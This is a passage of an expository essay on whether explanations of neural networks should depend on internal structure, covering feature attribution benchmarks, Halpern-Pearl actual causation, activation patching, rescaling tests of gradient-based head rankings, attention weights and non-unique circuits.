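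*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the criticism to models with continuous outputs and compares SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the all-or-nothing scores. For complex models, nuSHAP uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, so it can miss exceptions outside the sample.

The comparison covers 11 datasets and measures how well SHAP and nuSHAP agree on the top five features, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same order. Average agreement was 0.84 for a small dataset about iris flowers, 0.7 for another small dataset, at most 0.37 for one about incomes, and 0 for images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which overstates the results for the smaller datasets. Low agreement also doesn't show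 which tool is better, since they estimate different quantities. Speed doesn't clearly favor either tool, since SHAP took 281 seconds on average on the digits and nuSHAP took 49, but SHAP was faster on several small datasets.

The 2026 paper quotes one defense of SHAP by other researchers, which acknowledges the method's limitations but cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in scientific discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". They also reject the suggestion that experts should check SHAP's results, because such checks are error-prone for complex models. They are right that citations can't settle the matter. But Marques-Silva co-wrote the criticism and all these repairs, and the repairs assume that relevance is the right standard.

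### A test against a causal ground truth

Checking which scores are right requires a standard that doesn't come from the methods being tested. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses responsibility, a measure from the theory of actual causation. A variable's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing this one changes the output. If no such changes exist, its responsibility is 0. When x and y are both true in "x or y", each has a responsibility of 1/2, because the other must become false before changing it changes the output.

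By this standard too, x₄ in the four-feature example gets 0 and the others get 1. Switching off any one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ changes the output, but switching off x₄ keeps it at 0 whatever else changes.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated ten random formulas for each number of variables from three to ten. One set used only "and" and "or", and the other also used "not" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. For each formula, they trained a ReLU network with 12 inputs, including some dummies, until it gave the right output for every setting of the inputs. They compared each method's scores with the true responsibilities. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is 0 when they have the same proportions.

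| Method | Function-based? | And/or, 3 variables | And/or, 10 variables | All operators, 3 variables | All operators, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | Yes | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | No | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Gradient | Yes | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | Yes | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
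| KernelSHAP | Yes | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
| Gradient × input | Yes | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.342 |

Invariance to rewriting did not predict accuracy well in this experiment. DeepLIFT, the only structure-based method in the table, did about as well as integrated gradients at every size and better than Shapley values. Gradient × input, which is function-based on any network with a gradient, did worst at nearly every size. The experiment did not rewrite any network, so it doesn't show how much rewriting would have changed DeepLIFT's scores.

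The researchers' own tool, B-ReX, came closest to the standard. It masks blocks of variables, finds the smallest combinations that make a block decisive, and then splits the important blocks further. The researchers designed it to approximate responsibility, so it is not surprising that it did best on a test of responsibility.

The gradient methods have a different difficulty. Training fixed each network's output only for inputs that were all true or false, not for values in between, so two networks that learned the same formula perfectly could get different integrated gradients. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues suggest that the gradients partly reflect whatever outputs the network happened to give for those in-between values. They attribute the weak results of Shapley values on the second set to operators such as "exclusive or", where setting a variable to true raises the output in some cases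 and lowers it in others.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the standard used. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated an older test, by Tritscher and colleagues, which counts how often a method's top features are exactly the relevant ones. In that test, an input is relevant only if changing it alone changes the value of the part of the formula that contains it. On a formula that joins two "exclusive or" parts with "and", the plain gradient was right 77 per cent of the time, DeepLIFT 73 per cent, B-ReX 64 per cent and Shapley values 54 per cent. The two standards differ even on "x or y" with both variables on, where the older test counts neither as relevant and responsibility gives each 1/2.

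## When should an explanation depend on the model's internal structure?

An explanation should depend on the model's internal structure when it is meant to show how the model produced an output, or what will happen if someone changes the model. Two models can compute the same function by different steps, and a method that looks only at the function gives both the same explanation.

In the standard example from the literature on causation, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. Philosophers call this preemption, because Suzy's rock broke the bottle before Billy's could.

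The bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws. Swapping the two names doesn't change this function, so any method that treats symmetric inputs alike must score them equally. With a baseline of no throws, the Shapley value gives each 1/2. Leave-one-out gives each 0, because the bottle still shatters when only one of them throws.

Dropping the symmetry requirement wouldn't help. If Billy's rock had arrived first, the function would be the same, so a function-based method would return the same scores. A method that singled out Suzy when her rock broke the bottle would also single her out when Billy's did.

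### Adding the events in between

Courts often use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened but for the act. This is leave-one-out under another name, and it clears both children. The best-known repair is a definition by Halpern and Pearl, which describes a situation by a set of variables and an equation for each one. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simplified version and applies it to the bottle. Besides the two throws and the shattering, the model has a variable for whether each rock hits:

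- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Under the 2015 definition, an event is a cause if the outcome passes the but-for test while we hold some other variables at their actual values. The event and the outcome must both have happened, and no smaller part of the event may be enough. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) generalizes this by counting A as a cause of B if, given some further true fact, B would not have happened without A. For Suzy, the further fact is that Billy's rock did not hit.

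| Situation | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still doesn't hit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row makes Suzy's throw a cause. No such row exists for Billy, because Suzy's rock hits regardless of what he does. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares several rival definitions and reports that Suzy's throw counts as the cause under all of them once the model contains these variables.

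If we write s and b for the two throws and substitute the equations into one another, the model becomes the formula s ∨ (b ∧ ¬s). The story in which Billy's rock arrives first gives b ∨ (s ∧ ¬b). Both formulas have the same truth table as s ∨ b, so the Halpern-Pearl verdict depends on more than the input-output function.

### Does the modeller choose the answer?

One could object that whoever adds the two "hits" variables has already decided who broke the bottle. Halpern and Pearl concede in *Causes and Explanations* that one could say they had "programmed the desired answer into the problem". They reply that Pearl had identified the earlier action as the cause in a similar case, using variables for what happens at each moment but none for whose projectile hit.

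Another of Halpern's examples makes the objection harder to dismiss. Lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would be enough to burn it down. The fire's equation is L ∨ M. Halpern rewrites it by adding variables for combinations of L and M, which changes the verdict:

| Equation for the fire | Variables added | Is lightning a cause? | Is the match a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
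| L ∨ M | none | only together with the match | only together with the lightning |
| (L ∧ ¬M) ∨ (¬L ∧ M) ∨ (L ∧ M) | one for each bracket | yes | yes |
| L ∨ (¬L ∧ M) | one for the bracket | yes | no |

In the last row, the bracket is false in the actual situation. If we hold it at false and take away the lightning, there is no fire, so lightning is a cause. Taking away the match changes nothing. The formula in this row has the same form as s ∨ (b ∧ ¬s), the formula for the bottle, but nothing in the story of the fire suggests that the lightning acted before the match.

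Halpern calls this dependence a feature of the definition. Including a variable for each way the fire could start suggests that the modeller cares which way it started. This defence works only if the added variables stand for something. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) suggest a rule that the values of different variables should not be logically related. Even if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit, somebody could catch Billy's rock in mid-air, so the rule allows a separate variable for whether his rock hits. If ¬L ∧ M is only shorthand for "a match and no lightning", nobody could change its value without changing L or M, so the rule would exclude it as a variable. It could stay if it stood for a separate event, such as a fire starting where the match fell.

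Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. Once the modeller has chosen them, however, the equations describe what would happen if somebody intervened, which is a matter of fact. The definition depends on which events are in the model and on the function that links each event to the others, but not on the formulas used to write those functions. For example, writing Billy's equation as b − b × (Suzy's rock hits) would not change any verdict.

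Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that under the 2005 version of the definition, adding variables to a model can keep switching an event between cause and non-cause indefinitely, even if the relations between the old variables stay the same. Suppose A and B both happen, independently. We can add a variable X that is normally 1, with B failing only if A and X are both 0. The 2005 version lets us set X to 0. B then depends on A, so A counts as a cause of B. Adding another variable can make A a non-cause again, and so on. Halpern also proves that if departures from the new variables' equations count as abnormal, and the definition ignores abnormal possibilities, adding variables can't turn a single event that is not a cause into one. He acknowledges that this is a strong assumption.

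Some explanation tools already use this theory but leave out the intermediate events that identify Suzy as the cause. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues treat a classifier as a causal model whose only variables are its inputs and output. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) does the same for pixels, so its method doesn't need access to the network's internals. Without intermediate events, Suzy and Billy each have responsibility 1/2.

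### How a network computes its output

A neural network produces its output through many intermediate events, and a researcher can record and change every one of them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the field aims to explain how a model transforms and combines information across its layers to produce behaviour. An input-output function can't show how the model does this, just as "Suzy or Billy throws" can't show whose rock hit.

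*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the usual experiment, activation patching. To find out which parts of a language model make a verb agree with its subject, a researcher runs the model on "The managers" and records the value of one part. The researcher then runs the model on "The manager" with that value swapped in, and measures how far the prediction moves from "is" towards "are".

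This is a but-for test, so it has the same weakness as the but-for test for the bottle. If two parts of the network are each enough to produce the answer, changing only one has no effect, and the researcher may miss both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that such redundancy is common in neural networks, but argues that the problem isn't specific to mechanistic interpretability, because everyone who studies causes by intervening has to deal with it. That is a fair reply to someone who rejects the method outright, but it doesn't help a researcher identify which causes a particular experiment missed.

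Mueller also warns that a result can depend on a step, and that step on an earlier event, without the result depending on the earlier event. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A search that keeps only the parts that affect the final output can therefore leave out steps that explain how another part works.

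Mueller found a case of this in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found a component in one of the model's layers that promotes the next item in a sequence, but could not show where that component's information came from. Mueller searched for what affects the component rather than what affects the final output. The first steps leading to the component detect particular numbers, later steps detect lists of numbers, and still later steps detect increasing numbers.

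### Steps and scales

Not everything inside a network is a step in this sense. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 1), with an outgoing weight of 3. Multiply its incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. ReLU multiplies along with its input, so ReLU(20x − 10) is 10 × ReLU(2x − 1), and the outgoing weight of 0.3 cancels the 10. At x = 2, the two versions compare as follows:

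| Quantity | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight and bias | 2 and −1 | 20 and −10 |
| Value of the neuron | 3 | 30 |
| Outgoing weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Output | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient with respect to the input x | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient with respect to the incoming weight | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient with respect to the outgoing weight | 3 | 30 |

Suppose a second neuron adds ReLU(4y) to the output. Scoring each input by the size of its first-layer weight gives x a score of 2 and y a score of 4. After the rescaling, x gets 20 and y still gets 4, although the output is the same for every x and y.

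The rescaling is like switching from metres to decimetres. The neuron becomes active for the same inputs as before, and switching it off still removes the same amount from the output. By contrast, networks F and G, the earlier pair that subtracted 1 in different places, compute the same output in different steps, because the neuron that receives x₁ becomes active at 0 in one network and at 1 in the other.

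A score can therefore depend on the steps of a computation without depending on the scale of its weights. DeepLIFT gives F and G different scores but passes the rescaling test, because the factor of 10 cancels in its ratios. LRP also passes, apart from the small effect of its ε, but weight size fails. An explanation of how a network works can reasonably differ between F and G, but there is no reason for it to differ between the two versions of the neuron above.

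### Gradients as a measure of importance

Transformers allow a similar rescaling. An attention layer has several "heads", each of which compares queries with keys by multiplying them. If we multiply a head's queries by c and divide its keys by c, every comparison stays the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses this rescaling to test methods that rank the parts of a network by the size of their gradients with respect to the weights. Kim notes that gradients with respect to the inputs stay the same, so the rescaling doesn't affect methods such as integrated gradients.

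The test is to rescale a trained model, confirm that its predictions haven't changed, and see whether the rankings have. Kim ran it on text and image classifiers and on language models with up to 1.1 billion weights. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads was still in the top three after rescaling.

Engineers use such rankings to prune models, removing the parts that seem least important. In one case, Kim pruned 22 heads from each of two equivalent versions of a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. The choices differed in only four heads, but one pruned model was right 94.84 per cent of the time and the other 50.92 per cent, which is close to chance. This was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

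Kim also proves that rescaling can put the heads in any order. Suppose a head's query and key gradients both have size 1. After rescaling by c, their combined size is √(c² + 1/c²), which is about 1.4 when c is 1 and about 10 when c is 10. This size has no upper limit, and each head has its own c, so anyone can raise the heads' scores one at a time until they are in the desired order.

Rescalings that preserve the function also happen in ordinary use. Software that compresses models often begins with one, and may then use gradients to decide what to remove. Kim's main remedies resemble the ones for Boolean formulas. A user can first put the model into a standard form, with the paired weights balanced, or can measure how removing each head changes the output. With these remedies, equivalent models led to the same decisions in every test.

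### Measuring hidden representations

In many networks, the coordinates inside a layer can also be rotated without changing the output, because the next layer can rotate them back. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) applies such rotations to a method for judging whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The method first counts how many directions in the model's internal data stand out from chance. It estimates chance by shuffling each coordinate separately.

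Suppose the data are points on a diagonal line, with a variance of 1 in each of two coordinates and 2 along the line. Shuffling each coordinate separately breaks the link between them and leaves a variance of about 1 in every direction, so the line stands out against the shuffled data. If we rotate the data until the line is horizontal, all the variance is in one coordinate. Shuffling then only reorders the points, so the variance along the line stays at 2 and the line no longer stands out.

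Karasan tested five language models on three kinds of text, with five rotations for each model. Rotating changed the count of directions at a median rate of 79 per cent and the final decision about the passage at a median rate of 26 per cent. Rerunning the method with different random shuffles and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. Scores that don't depend on the choice of coordinates stayed the same under rotation, and they told the two kinds of passage apart about as well as the method did.

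Similarity scores, which measure how alike two inputs look inside a network, stay the same when the internal representation is rotated, but some other changes alter them even though the network still computes the same function. Suppose a linear network represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their similarity, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, is 0. If the first layer's weights change so that the inputs become (1, 0) and (1, 1), the similarity rises to 1. The next layer can still recover the old values by subtracting the second number from the first, so the network's output can stay the same.

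Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derive every such solution for two-layer linear networks. They could arrange one network's internal representations in the shape of an elephant without affecting how well it did its task. They also show that two networks can have the same similarities and compute different functions. Only some solutions keep working well when the weights undergo small random changes, and in those solutions the similarities have to reflect the task. Similarity scores may therefore give some information about how robust a network is, even when they give little about its function.

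### Attention weights

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, because they show how much weight the network gives each word when it averages the words' values. They survive the rescaling of queries and keys. But suppose a head always gives the first word a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1. A network that multiplied the first word's value by 1.8 and the second's by 0.2, and then gave each a weight of 0.5, would produce the same output:

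0.9v₁ + 0.1v₂ = 0.5(1.8v₁) + 0.5(0.2v₂)

Anyone reading only the weights would conclude that the first word matters nine times as much in one network and equally in the other.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights can often produce nearly the same prediction, so the weights a model happens to use don't explain that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one wrong.

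The two sides were partly answering different questions. If other weights would have given the same prediction, a high weight on a word is poor evidence that the prediction depended on that word. The weights still accurately record one step in the computation, just as saying that Suzy hit the bottle accurately describes what happened to it. To find out what that step contributed, a researcher also needs to know the values that the weights multiply and what the later layers do with the result.

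### Can more than one mechanism fit?

A network may not have a single mechanism that researchers can find, even when every weight is fixed. A network could compute the exclusive or of x and y as (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (¬x ∧ y), or as (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬(x ∧ y). These formulas have the same truth table but different intermediate steps, so looking inside the network should reveal which one it uses.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" perfectly. The paper tried the two main strategies researchers use.

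One strategy starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then interprets its neurons. Many circuits worked perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The other strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for neurons that match its steps. To test a match, it replaces the neurons' values with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and each passed perfectly in several places in the same network.

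If two circuits both work, the network may have two routes to the answer, and a correct explanation should then mention both. The results for algorithms are more troubling, because two incompatible claims about what the network is doing can both pass the strictest version of this test. We don't yet know how often this happens in large networks, where nobody can check every candidate.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict what the network will do or help people control it. Those who want more could use stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

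### If two models always behave alike, does the difference matter?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that a model's internal structure matters only to people who want to predict its outputs on untested inputs, or to edit or retrain it. If two models give the same output on every possible input, replacing one with the other will never affect anyone who uses them.

Equivalent models also agree on untested inputs, which weakens the point about those inputs. Structure can still be useful evidence about how a model will behave on them, since nobody can run a large model on every input. Mueller's analysis suggests that the component in Pythia responds mainly to sequences of numbers, so a researcher might predict that it will have less effect on sequences of days of the week, and then test that. But if a score changes when somebody rescales a neuron without changing the model's behaviour,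 the score can't be reliable evidence about that behaviour.

Editing and retraining are different because they can make equivalent models behave differently, as the two versions of the neuron above show. For the last row of the table, each weight and the bias move by 0.01 times their gradient, as in one training step towards a higher output.

| What somebody does to the network | Output of the original at x = 2 | Output of the rescaled version at x = 2 |
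|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 9 |
| Switches the neuron off | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds every weight to a whole number | 9 | 0 |
| Trains it for one step | 9.54 | 18.01 |

The scale is irrelevant to how the network computes its output, but it strongly affects how training or rounding will change the network. A raw gradient is needed to predict the next training step, even though it is a poor measure of a head's importance.

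The sceptic's list also leaves out questions about how a particular result came about. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has high debts or lives in a certain district. Two programs apply this policy, and each stops at the first reason to refuse. One checks debts first, and the other checks the district first. They always make the same decisions, but they refuse an applicant with high debts in that district for different reasons. The function alone reveals the district rule, because the lender refuses people there even if they have no debts, but it can't show whether the lender used that rule against this applicant.

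Sometimes whether an outcome is acceptable depends on how it came about. Halpern and Pass give the example of a loan decision that depends on gender both through salary and through a prejudice about who repays loans. Somebody might accept the effect through salary but not through prejudice, even though the overall effect of gender on the decision could be the same either way. To separate the two, Halpern and Pass hold the applicant's perceived reliability at its actual value and ask how changing the applicant's gender would affect the decision through salary alone. This requires a model of the decision that includes salary and perceived reliability as separate steps.
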